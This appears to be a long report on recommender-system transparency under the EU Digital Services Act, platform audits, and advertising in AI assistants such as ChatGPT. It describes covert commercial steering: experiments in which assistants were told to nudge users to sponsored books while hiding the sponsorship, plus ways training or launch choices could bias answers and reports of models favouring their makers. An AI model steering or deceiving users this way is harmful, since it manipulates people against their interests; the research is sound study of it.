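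The testers could see whether the app remembered their choice, but not whether the feed without profiling was actually free of it. Solarova and colleagues raise the same doubt about the official audits, which can confirm that such a feed exists but cannot rule out that it still uses behavioural data in some other form.

### How many people switch

Public data on how many people use these feeds is hard to find. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. Fabbri leaves open whether people who are given more control will use it.

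A low number would be hard to interpret anyway. People may like personalised feeds, and DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the usefulness of a completely unpersonalised feed "quite debatable". They may also never have found the option, or have given up because the setting kept resetting. Bits of Freedom also complained that switching removed essential functions from the apps, but the courts did not rule on this because the group had not attached a claim to it. Meta could now separate these explanations by comparing Dutch users, whose choice persists, with users in neighbouring countries where the court's order does not apply.

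### X's published ranking code

Publishing code can disclose much more than listing parameters. Twitter (now X) released much of its ranking code in March 2023. The system predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. Notes published with the code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to moderators −369. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply would get 0.05 points for the like and 0.27 for the reply. Outsiders could see from the weights that Twitter valued replies far above likes, which they could not have learned from a parameter list that mentioned only "interactions".

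Readers still couldn't calculate the score of a real post. Twitter did not release the trained models that produced the probabilities or the data used to train them, so readers could see how the system used a probability such as 2% but not how the models arrived at it. Twitter also left out the code for recommending ads, the part most relevant to commercial influence.

Readers soon noticed that Twitter's published code had labels for posts by Elon Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and removed them. Its explanation may well be true, but outsiders could not verify it from the published code because they had no way to confirm that Twitter's servers were running the same code.

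In January 2026, X published code for a newer system, in which a model based on xAI's Grok handles much of what hand-written rules used to do. Auditors can learn less from the code of a system like this, since more of its behaviour depends on numbers learned in training. AI assistants are an extreme case, because the program that runs a language model can be short, and an auditor who read it would learn almost nothing about which hotel the model is likely to recommend.

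### Attaching a test to a statement

Disclosure is still useful because a company can be held to what it publishes. If TikTok turned out to boost accounts for having many followers, its own explanation would be evidence against it. Without that explanation, the company could say it had never promised otherwise. The Dutch case shows that courts will enforce these articles when the breach is visible, though the court in that case was enforcing a user control rather than the disclosure of parameters.

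Holznagel is more sceptical in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, calling Articles 27 and 38 "nice to have" and doubting that they can substantially limit the risks of recommender systems. This seems right for commercial steering as long as the disclosures stay general. An accurate list of parameters could fit many different rankings, and users want to know about the one they see.

An assistant's operator might declare "we rank by helpfulness", whether or not Article 27 requires a disclosure. It would be almost impossible to disprove this claim from the assistant's answers. Suppose the cottages in Santa Fe appear in 120 of 1,000 answers, and in 180 after their owner starts paying. The operator can reply that the owner also supplied better photographs and up-to-date prices, which made the cottages a more helpful suggestion.

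A better statement would be "if we remove all advertisers' bids and ask the same questions again, each hotel appears about as often as before", because a test could show it to be false. With 1,000 answers in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about three percentage points only one time in twenty, so a gap of six would be strong evidence against the statement. Outsiders cannot remove the bids, so the operator would have to run the test or let someone else run it.

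The nearest equivalent of a feed without profiling would be a setting that makes the assistant ignore past chats and other personal data. Users could check for themselves whether the setting persists, as Bits of Freedom did with Meta's feeds. The setting would give users more privacy, but the owner of the cottages could still pay to have them recommended to everyone.

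## What the independent audit reports show

Bits of Freedom and its helpers could see only what Meta's apps showed them. An auditor under Article 37 of the DSA can ask for code, internal records and interviews with staff. Auditors have used this access to find many late notices and incomplete reports, but rarely to test what a recommender or ad system does.

### From hiring the auditor to the company's reply

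The service chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the rules meant to keep the auditor independent despite this arrangement. The auditing firm must have no conflict of interest and enough technical expertise, and it cannot keep the same client indefinitely.

The consultancy FTI audited X in 2024 and made the usual declarations in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. It stated that nobody on the team had worked on anything for X in the previous twelve months, that its fee did not depend on the result, and that it had not exceeded ten years as X's auditor under Article 37. No auditor could have exceeded that limit, because the DSA was less than two years old.

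The service then gives the auditor its data and any benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor examines each duty separately. FTI's list for X has 78 duties, from publishing a contact address to assessing risks to elections.

Most auditors work to ISAE 3000, an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. Solarova and colleagues list the techniques it allows: inspecting documents or code, watching a procedure, questioning staff, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. To check that paid posts carry a label, for example, an auditor might read the policy, interview the manager responsible, and publish a test post. The standard assumes that a working control will keep working until somebody changes it. That is reasonable for an approval form, but less so for a recommender system that keeps retraining on new data.

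The auditor gives an opinion on each duty or states that it could not reach one. One negative opinion normally makes the overall opinion negative. Google explains in its reply to its auditor that any opinion short of fully positive should come with recommendations and, where applicable, a deadline.

That reply, called an audit implementation report, is the last step, in which the service sets out what it will change or why it refuses. The auditor does not check these promises at the time. In X (2025), the company's second audit report, the auditor notes that its procedures did not cover X's implementation report, so readers must wait for a later audit to learn whether a change worked.

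### What auditors left out of the first round

Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. Three of the large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

Holznagel read most of the reports and found five shortcomings. Auditors did not assess compliance with duties that regulators were already investigating, avoided interpreting the law, did little testing, judged risk assessments mainly by their paperwork, and refrained from forming opinions on recommender systems.

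The audits leave large gaps. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY said it withheld conclusions because the European Commission might have evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which all three firms belong, had advised auditors to do this in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

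That fear is understandable, but Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits the gaps, and EY itself wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. The duties KPMG skipped included TikTok's ad repository, which the Commission provisionally found in breach the following May. Readers therefore had no auditor's view of the repository in the year it would have been most useful.

When auditors did examine a duty, they often let the company decide what the law meant. Under its contract with Meta, EY does not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Meta decided, for instance, that handling a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The practice continued in the second round. Apple (2025) lists defining ambiguous terms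 and developing benchmarks among its own responsibilities in the audit report for its App Store.

Publishing these definitions is useful because it lets outsiders challenge them. But an auditor who accepts them checks only whether the company follows its own reading of the law. This probably explains why EY examined Facebook's non-profiled feed but did not object that the app kept switching it off. Meta later lost its case in Amsterdam over that fault.

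In its report on YouTube, EY explicitly declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar language. EY explained that algorithms may make errors or favour certain results, but as Holznagel points out, this is a reason to examine them. The Commission's detailed audit rules are partly to blame, since they require tests only where an auditor has "reasonable doubts".

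EY looked at the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender system and reported that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. This is a real check on the disclosure that Article 27 requires, and no outsider could have done it.

Auditors were just as cautious about the risk assessments that Article 34 requires. A service must do these every year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Albert found at least three reports in which the auditor recommended a clearer policy on when a launch requires an assessment, but did not say whether any particular launch should have had one. Putting ads into an AI assistant might require an assessment, and an auditor who followed this approach would check only whether the company had a procedure for deciding.

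FTI's audit of X was different. FTI gave opinions on duties under investigation, and it was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the assessment and reduction of risks. Its team included a machine-learning specialist. FTI also ran tests, which showed that X's form for reporting illegal content worked everywhere, although X had said it was available only inside the EU. This did not break the law, but an interview with X's managers would not have revealed it.

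### The same duty under two auditors

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They examined duties including Article 27(3), which requires a control for switching between ranking options, and Article 26(3), which bans ads targeted by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their health or political opinions.

| | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
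|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the recommender option | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the settings worked throughout the audit period |
| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that a contract makes the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that the system blocks ads containing forbidden keywords |

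EY's test for YouTube has the best design in the table, because EY changed one thing and checked the results. But EY reported only that the user's choices "influence the main parameters". If a user turned off a topic that had filled 30% of the feed, a fall to 29% and a fall to 5% would both count as influence. Kaplan and colleagues, who tested TikTok's "Not interested" button from outside, did publish the size of the effect.

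None of the three tests on sensitive data can establish whether platforms use it to target ads. A keyword filter checks the words in an ad, but the law covers how the platform picks the audience. An ad for glucose monitors could contain no forbidden word and still reach people chosen because they watch videos about diabetes. Even if "diabetes" is removed from the advertiser's menu, another category, such as sugar-free cooking, could select many of the same people. A contract shows who would be responsible for misuse, but a company can sign one without anyone checking the data.

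Auditors who are frank about their limits can make a client look worse than a client whose auditor is vague. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it could not verify something. YouTube received a positive conclusion on recognising minors after EY wrote that it had validated the system "with reasonable accuracy", without giving an accuracy figure or a method.

Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of the reports, about 180 pages in all. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, but the public cannot judge them.

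### Influencer posts, which the platform did not sell

Instagram knows when a hotel pays it to show an ad, but it may not know when the hotel gives an influencer a free weekend in return for a video. The DSA's definition of an advertisement covers only what a platform shows in return for payment, so it leaves out the influencer's video. Article 26(2) addresses such videos by requiring platforms to give users a way to declare commercial content and to show that declaration clearly to viewers.

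In *DSA Audits*, Annabell compared how auditors checked the disclosure of paid content on eight platforms in the first round of audits. All eight passed. Seven offered a switch that adds a label such as "Paid Partnership", while X told users to type a hashtag such as #ad.

The only step every auditor took was to ask management how the system worked. The auditors of the seven platforms with a switch all tried to reach it, but only five checked whether viewers could see the label, and only two checked whether the label existed in other EU languages. Only Deloitte gave its sample size, which for LinkedIn was one video.

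EY's report on Pinterest does not mention the "paid partnership" label that Pinterest promotes to influencers. It instead describes the labels "Promoted by" and "Sponsored by" and says they appear automatically, which does not match Pinterest's policy. EY may have confused the tool for advertisers with the tool for influencers.

The audits led YouTube and Facebook to promise improvements. EY noticed that people uploading ordinary YouTube videos from the mobile app could not declare them as commercial, and YouTube agreed to add that option. Facebook promised to list every place where commercial posts appear. FTI asked X to introduce a proper label, but X declined, partly because FTI had already given it a positive opinion.

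The auditors checked whether platforms had a switch for declaring commercial posts, and the law mostly requires no more than that. Annabell even thinks FTI went too far in remarking that X could not detect undeclared posts, because Article 26(2) does not require platforms to look for them. A platform can therefore pass its audit even if most of its influencers ignore the switch.

An AI assistant can also repeat paid promotion that its operator did not sell. A travel blog may praise cottages in Santa Fe because their owner paid the blogger, and the assistant may repeat the praise but leave out the blog's small sponsorship notice. An auditor who checked only the operator's advertising contracts would miss this.

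### Better marks in the second round

The best figures for the second round of reports, published in late 2025, are in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits and, on its page for the benchmark, asks readers whether they are ready for theirs. Anyone can check its counts against the public reports, but its description of them as "steady improvement" deserves more caution.

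Of 23 services, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The video-chat site Stripchat received a positive one and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while Facebook and Instagram received none because of the number of open investigations. For individual duties, the results look much better:

| Opinions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
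| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible. A service with 78 duties and a 6% failure rate fails four or five of them, and one failure is normally enough for a negative overall opinion. Readers can therefore learn very little from the overall opinion about how well a service complied.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. KPMG's percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so withholding an opinion on a failing duty raises the share of positive opinions. Suppose auditors judge 100 duties and give 72 positive opinions, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative. If they decline to judge five of the failing duties the next year, 95 opinions remain. The positive share rises to 76% and the negative share falls to 6%, though nothing has changed on the platform. We don't know how much of the reported improvement came about this way, but it did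 happen with X, where FTI gave negative opinions on risk and its successor gave no opinion on it.

Wikipedia's results are also hard to explain. It received no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. Either its compliance collapsed or, as seems more likely, its auditor became much stricter.

Audit opinions on recommender systems improved the most. In the first round, between 13% and 25% of opinions on the parts of Articles 27 and 38 were negative, and in the second round none were. Yet KPMG reports that many services still explain too little about how they weight their parameters, although Article 27 requires them to explain the parameters' relative importance. Auditors apparently raised this omission in comments instead of giving negative opinions. The reports came out several weeks after the Amsterdam court ruled against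 Meta's feed settings.

KPMG reports that the share of negative opinions on Article 39, the ad repository duty, fell from roughly 63% to 19%. ÖIAT's researchers took a less favorable view after searching four repositories in April 2026. On the duty to label ads and explain their targeting, 37% of services received comments, often about missing labels or incomplete targeting data.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December that some services had yet to publish their third-round reports, so it is too early for comparable totals. They found that child safety dominates this year's documents and that companies now treat generative AI as part of most risks. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, written by KPMG staff, the new audits also cover a code of conduct on disinformation,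 which includes commitments about where ads appear.

The public still cannot tell from the audits whether platforms' protections against harmful advertising work. The European Commission's study *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026) concludes that the DSA as a whole has not made this clearer.

### How much of this is a beginner's problem

In the auditors' defense, nobody had done this before. Zornetta notes that financial auditors rely on standards developed over decades, while platforms use different metrics and reporting formats. The DSA also does not define words such as "frequently". If an auditor invented a strict threshold, the client might complain and the Commission might contradict it.

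This explains some of the weak testing, but not EY's refusal to interpret the law, which was a term of the contract. FTI worked under the same new rules in the same year. It used readability tests to decide whether X's terms of service were "intelligible", and it published the benchmark. Other auditors could have done the same, which would have let readers challenge their benchmarks.

The many negative opinions show that auditors do not simply approve their clients, and Zornetta argues that the audits exposed real discrepancies in platforms' transparency reporting. But the failures are concentrated in areas where an auditor can count something. In the second round, 43% of services failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to content they reported and how to contest the decision. An auditor can check this by sampling cases and comparing two dates. Auditors have no similar routine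 for deciding whether a ranking favours an advertiser, and negative opinions on that question are scarce.

The charge that auditors depend on their clients rests mainly on what happened at X. FTI gave X negative opinions, and X rejected FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's open investigation. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Every opinion it gave on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

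Albert reasonably considers this a conspicuous choice. Still, only two of the 19 original services, X and AliExpress, changed auditors, and some audit regimes require companies to rotate them. Pornhub, by contrast, still had FTI as its auditor in 2026, even though FTI had rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors two years in a row. But Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, which shows that a company can keep a strict auditor and still ignore its findings.

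These cases are too few to show how often fees soften an opinion. The effect of the contracts is easier to see, because the auditors wrote down what they would not interpret or judge. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms and publicly funded auditors as possible remedies for dependence. Either might help, but a publicly funded auditor who accepted the platform's definitions and tested one video would produce much the same report.

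### Questions for an assistant's auditor

ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine, so OpenAI will have to hire an auditor too. Several questions from the platform audits would apply directly to a claim that ads do not influence an assistant's answers.

An audit's result depends partly on who defined "influence". If the operator defines it as an advertiser editing the text, a claim of no influence could be true even when an advertiser's bid moves its website up the list of sources the assistant reads. The auditor should write and publish its own definition, and say where the operator's is narrower.

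Readers would also need to know what the auditor compared, how many answers it used, and how small a difference it could have detected. "We inspected the system and found no influence" would be no more informative than EY's sentence about YouTube. If the auditor reported that it compared 1,000 answers in each condition and could have missed a difference of two percentage points, readers could judge how strong the evidence was.

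KPMG could not establish that TikTok's settings had worked for the whole audit period, because the recommender systems kept changing. An assistant's operator may replace the model, the system prompt and the search index several times a year, so a test in March would be weak evidence about the version people used in October. The auditor should therefore state which versions it tested and which it did not.

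The influencer audits suggest also asking how an assistant handles commercial material from outside the company, such as sponsored reviews and sellers' product descriptions. Readers of an audit can check whether the assistant keeps a sponsorship notice when it summarises a page, and whether the auditor tested this on more than one page.

The claim may fall outside the audit. Article 37 covers the duties in the DSA and any commitments a company makes under the DSA's codes of conduct and crisis protocols, but a promise on the company's own website is neither. An auditor could examine ChatGPT's ad labels, repository and published parameters and give a positive opinion on each without ever comparing answers written with and without ads. If OpenAI made the same promise under an Article 46 code of conduct for online advertising, the auditor would have to check it.

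## What the companies say about keeping ads apart from answers

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers may fall outside its audit under the DSA, so for now the public mostly has to trust the company. The promise is still evidence, because OpenAI knows how its system works and a false statement to more than a billion weekly users would seriously harm the company if an employee or a court exposed it. But OpenAI also profits when people believe the promise, so it matters how specific the promise is and whether anyone could catch the company breaking it.

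### From a US test to billions of dollars a year

In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* summarises a report that by late 2025 the company was discussing ads that could appear within AI answers or alongside them. OpenAI launched only the second kind. On 9 February 2026, it began showing labelled ads below answers to adults in the United States on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no ads.

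ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. The Next Web (2026) put its annualised revenue, which projects recent revenue over twelve months, at $100 million on 1 April. OpenAI announced $1 billion on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's finance chief, quoted in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), gave figures of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The $2 billion figure is probably the better guide, because the $3 billion figure projects a shopping peak over a whole year.

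The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the total number of countries at 89.

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income, which the company projected at about $35 billion for 2026. But *Again, What About the AI Ads?* (Battelle, 2026) mentions a promise of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, fifty times the pace before the holidays. Keeping ads apart from answers costs OpenAI little today, but it could become expensive if ad revenue grows more slowly than promised.

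### How the system chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in a 21 October 2026 post on its *Engineering* page, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the system's steps.

Suppose a user asks for a quiet place to stay near Santa Fe. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning). It then searches an index for ads with similar embeddings. A language model with extra training for this job uses the chat to suggest candidates, perhaps the Pueblo & Pine cottages and a hotel chain. Further checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break OpenAI's policies, are meant for a different audience or have run out of budget.

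An auction, not the language model, then decides the placement and the price. Qiu and Mei, drawing on OpenAI's advertiser documentation, describe it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. If the cottages bid $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, they score 2.4. If the chain bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, it scores 2.0. The cottages win and pay $2.50 a click, because 2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. OpenAI's real formula uses more signals than this.

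A final check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. If an ad passes, a separate model writes a neutral introduction for it, and the ad appears below the answer. OpenAI says the ad services, models and code are separate from those that produce the answer, so a slow or broken ad system doesn't delay ChatGPT's reply.

OpenAI has already changed its description of how ads are ranked. Its launch statement, also published as *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), said that when several advertisers competed, the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. The current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, lists both relevance and advertisers' bids. The change doesn't break the promise about answers, but it shows how much of the product can change while the principles stay the same. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, noticed on the second day that OpenAI had reserved the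 right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying.

### The case for answer independence

OpenAI says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," and calls this principle answer independence. In its launch statement, the company also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. According to the help page, advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the responses, and ChatGPT cannot see the ads by default.

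OpenAI has also used narrower wording. Its representative Awan says in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) that ads "do not influence the core organic model". That could be true even if advertisers could pay to change answers, since bids added at the retrieval step would affect an answer without changing the model. The broader wording is therefore a better standard for judging OpenAI.

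The rule about late ads is good evidence that ChatGPT doesn't write its answers around the auction winner, since that would be hard to do if it doesn't wait for the auction. The rule is weaker evidence against influence arranged in advance, since an operator could prepare a list of favoured advertisers the day before.

With personalisation on, the ad system can use ChatGPT's responses as well as the user's messages. Based on OpenAI's description, we should therefore expect ads to match the answers above them. If ChatGPT recommends desert cottages and an ad for cottages follows, the system may have chosen the ad because of the answer.

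Users can also bring an ad into a conversation by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu. ChatGPT can then answer questions about the ad, and later chats can draw on that conversation if the user allows ChatGPT to refer to past ones. OpenAI says that advertisers do not influence these responses, but the model's input then includes material that an advertiser supplied, which probably affects some of them. This is a minor exception to the separation of ads and answers, because the user chose to ask about the ad.

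The commercial argument for believing OpenAI may be stronger than the technical one. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than ads, and many subscribers pay for answers they can rely on. If ChatGPT became known for selling recommendations, OpenAI could lose far more than ads bring in. Qiu and Mei similarly argue that platforms that cannot identify and control commercial influence must either give up advertising or risk their reputation.

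Labelled ads also seem to sell well enough. So far 100,000 advertisers have tried them, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted in January that advertisers would be content with a labelled box. In *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a measurement firm reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than its average for search ads. This is a single favourable case, chosen by the company selling the ads. Still, an operator with a product like this has less reason to take the large risk of secretly letting advertisers influence its answers.

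But the risk to a company's reputation deters it from steering answers toward advertisers only if someone might discover the steering. In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without defining the metrics. This may well be accurate, but users who cannot recognise a paid sentence would not lose trust because of one, so trust could stay stable whether answers were honest or steering was well hidden. OpenAI is developing pilots with two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, to evaluate for advertisers whether conversations are suitable places for their ads, but no announced pilot checks for users whether advertisers influenced the conversation.

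### Other companies' policies

Microsoft's policy resembles OpenAI's. Qiu and Mei, who compared official documents as of May 2026, report that Copilot shows ads below its response and uses the whole conversation in a session to choose them. An "ad voice" explains how each ad relates to the chat. Copilot therefore generates text to introduce an ad, as ChatGPT does, but keeps that text apart from the answer.

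Google allows ads closer to the generated text. They can appear above or below an AI Overview and, in some markets, inside it. Google ranks them through its existing ad auctions. Qiu and Mei's summary of Google's policy covers ad placement and selection but mentions no equivalent of answer independence. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, its separate assistant app. An ad in Gemini today would show that the plans had changed, but only Google's internal documents could show that the statement was false when Google made it.

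Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see on Facebook and its other platforms. Its assistant also has a shopping mode. Qiu and Mei found that Meta's official documents did not disclose any paid placement or advertiser ranking in the assistant's responses. The lack of disclosure isn't a promise that there is none, so there is no claim for anyone to disprove.

Anthropic makes the broadest commitment. It says that Claude will remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence by advertisers on responses, and no unsolicited placement of other companies' products. Anyone can check the promise about sponsored links, because a single one would break it. The promise about advertiser influence is as hard to verify from outside as OpenAI's, because advertisers could influence responses without any visible ad. The commitment concerns advertisers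 and third parties, so Claude would not obviously break it by favouring Anthropic's own coding tools over better ones.

Perplexity has reportedly withdrawn from advertising after selling sponsored follow-up questions, but it still has a commercial interest in shopping. US users can buy products through its Instant Buy feature. Perplexity says on its help page that an algorithm ranks the listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

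These claims differ most in who could prove them wrong:

| Claim | Observation that would refute it | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ads carry a clear label and stay separate from answers | An ad without a label | Any user, if the payment is obvious; otherwise the advertiser or OpenAI |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT cannot see ads by default | ChatGPT repeatedly gives details that appear only in an ad nobody shared with it | Any user who sees ads |
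| OpenAI: ads do not influence answers | Answers change when only the ads or bids change | OpenAI, or an auditor with inside access |
| Microsoft: ads appear below Copilot's response | An ad inside the response | Any user, if it has a label; otherwise the advertiser or Microsoft |
| Google: existing auctions rank ads in AI Overviews | An ad that won its place by some other agreement | Google or the advertiser |
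| Anthropic: no sponsored links in Claude | One sponsored link | Any user |
| Anthropic: advertisers do not influence Claude's responses | A company pays, and its product appears more often as a result | Anthropic, or an auditor with inside access; the company could reveal the payment |
| Perplexity: advertisers cannot buy a place among related products | An invoice for such a place | Perplexity or the advertiser |

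Advertisers are useful witnesses because a company can't sell a placement without telling the buyer. OpenAI would find it very hard to keep paid recommendations secret if it offered them to 100,000 businesses. A large hidden market in answers is therefore unlikely, but this doesn't rule out a private deal with one big customer or a company steering answers for its own benefit.

Users on ChatGPT's Free plan can switch off ads in exchange for fewer messages and less access to tools, and OpenAI says this does not change how ChatGPT answers. Users can roughly check this by comparing answers with ads on and off. However, reduced access to tools could explain any difference, and even if the answers match, the same commercial bias could shape both. Researchers have measured ChatGPT's ads from outside, but a clean test of whether ads influence answers requires OpenAI's own records.

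### What separation leaves open

OpenAI's separation of ads from answers applies while ChatGPT is writing an answer. But the company made many of the decisions that shape the answer long before then, and some of its commercial interests don't involve the ad system. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or its rivals use the following channels to steer users for money, but the channels are untested, and an operator could use most of them without breaking a narrow promise about ads.

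Training is the least visible way for ads to influence answers. Developers train models partly by scoring sample answers and adjusting the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. If the score included ad clicks or purchases, the model would learn to write whatever led to them, without any advertiser changing an answer directly. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that users cannot check this without access to the training process. OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which would rule this out unless its measure of helpfulness rewards sales, as it would if a booking counted as a sign of useful advice. The scoring rules would show whether it does, but only the company or an auditor with inside access could read them.

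A company could also introduce a bias by choosing which version of a model to launch. Suppose users rate two versions as equally helpful, but 20 users in 1,000 click an ad after version A's answers and 22 do after version B's, because B more often suggests a weekend away instead of a nearby walk. If the company then chooses by revenue, it launches B. Ten launches with the same 10% gain would raise the number of users who click from 20 in 1,000 to about 52, even though the ad system never altered an answer.

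The way advertisers pay makes it more tempting to launch whichever version earns more. An operator that charges each time an ad is shown earns the same whatever the user does next, while one that charges per click earns more if the answer leaves the user ready to buy. OpenAI introduced payment per click in May, and by August most campaigns used either that or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. One of OpenAI's principles puts user trust and experience above revenue. Launch records could show the company breaking that principle if it chose a version that users liked less, but if users liked two versions equally, choosing the more profitable one would not contradict it. NYU Stern's proposal to keep the ad teams apart from the teams that align the models would help with training, but it would help less with launch decisions, because somebody above both teams makes them.

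Content partners are a different case because the money usually goes from the AI company to the publisher. A company that has paid for a publisher's articles might want its assistant to cite them often, or the contract might require it. If partners got a small bonus in the search ranking, OpenAI could still truthfully say that no ad had influenced the answer. The contracts would show whether partners were promised such a bonus, but the company would have to rerun the search without it to measure its effect.

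Checkout within an assistant gives its operator a more direct interest in what it recommends. Qiu and Mei list buying features from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, some of which let users buy without leaving the assistant. If an operator took a 2% fee on bookings, it would earn $8 from a $400 stay, more than three times the $2.50 from a click in the auction example. It would earn nothing from an equally good hotel that the user had to book elsewhere. The operator would have this incentive even though the fee is not an ad, and even if the hotel had not asked for any favour. To test whether fees affect recommendations, the operator could hide from the assistant which hotels pay them and see whether its recommendations change.

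An assistant could recommend its maker's own subscription, coding tool or travel service over a rival's without any payment or contract, and some models do favour their makers in tests.

Large business partners can have several interests at once. Since September, Amazon has sold ChatGPT ad space to other advertisers. *Amazon Owns the Buyer, OpenAI Owns the Moment* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Amazon was also the top retail advertiser in ChatGPT during the spring and summer, while it blocked OpenAI's assistant from reading its catalogue. If a later deal opened the catalogue, Amazon's products would probably appear in more answers. Users might benefit from the wider choice, but it would be hard to say whether the ad business had helped bring about the deal.

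OpenAI is also adding commercial conversations that are separate from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, a feature the company began testing in September that lets a user who clicks an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business. Such an agent could praise what its sponsor sells without breaking OpenAI's promise of answer independence. The promise would still protect the user's conversation with ChatGPT, as long as the user remembered whether ChatGPT or the sponsored agent was talking.

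## Experiments on whether users notice and follow commercial steering

OpenAI's report that ads have not reduced trust in ChatGPT is reassuring only if users can recognise a steered answer. Outsiders can't test this in ChatGPT because they can't switch steering on and off, but researchers can build their own assistant, tell it to promote certain products, and watch what people do. In the experiments so far, many people followed the steering, often without noticing it, and "Sponsored" labels protected them less than one might hope.

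### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book they would later receive. They ran two experiments, in January and February 2026, and preregistered their hypotheses. The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40.

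Each person saw a set of books, a fifth of which the system had randomly marked as sponsored, although no publisher had paid. Because the marking was random, sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to an assistant running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. For each search of the catalogue, it fetched five books, one of them sponsored. The researchers tested four versions of this assistant:

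- **Neutral:** it put the sponsored book first but showed every book's original description.
- **Persuading:** its system prompt told it to "strongly nudge" users towards sponsored books and never to mention the sponsorship.
- **Labelled:** it persuaded just as hard, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed:** it had to persuade subtly enough that participants would not notice any bias.

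| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading assistant | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled assistant | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
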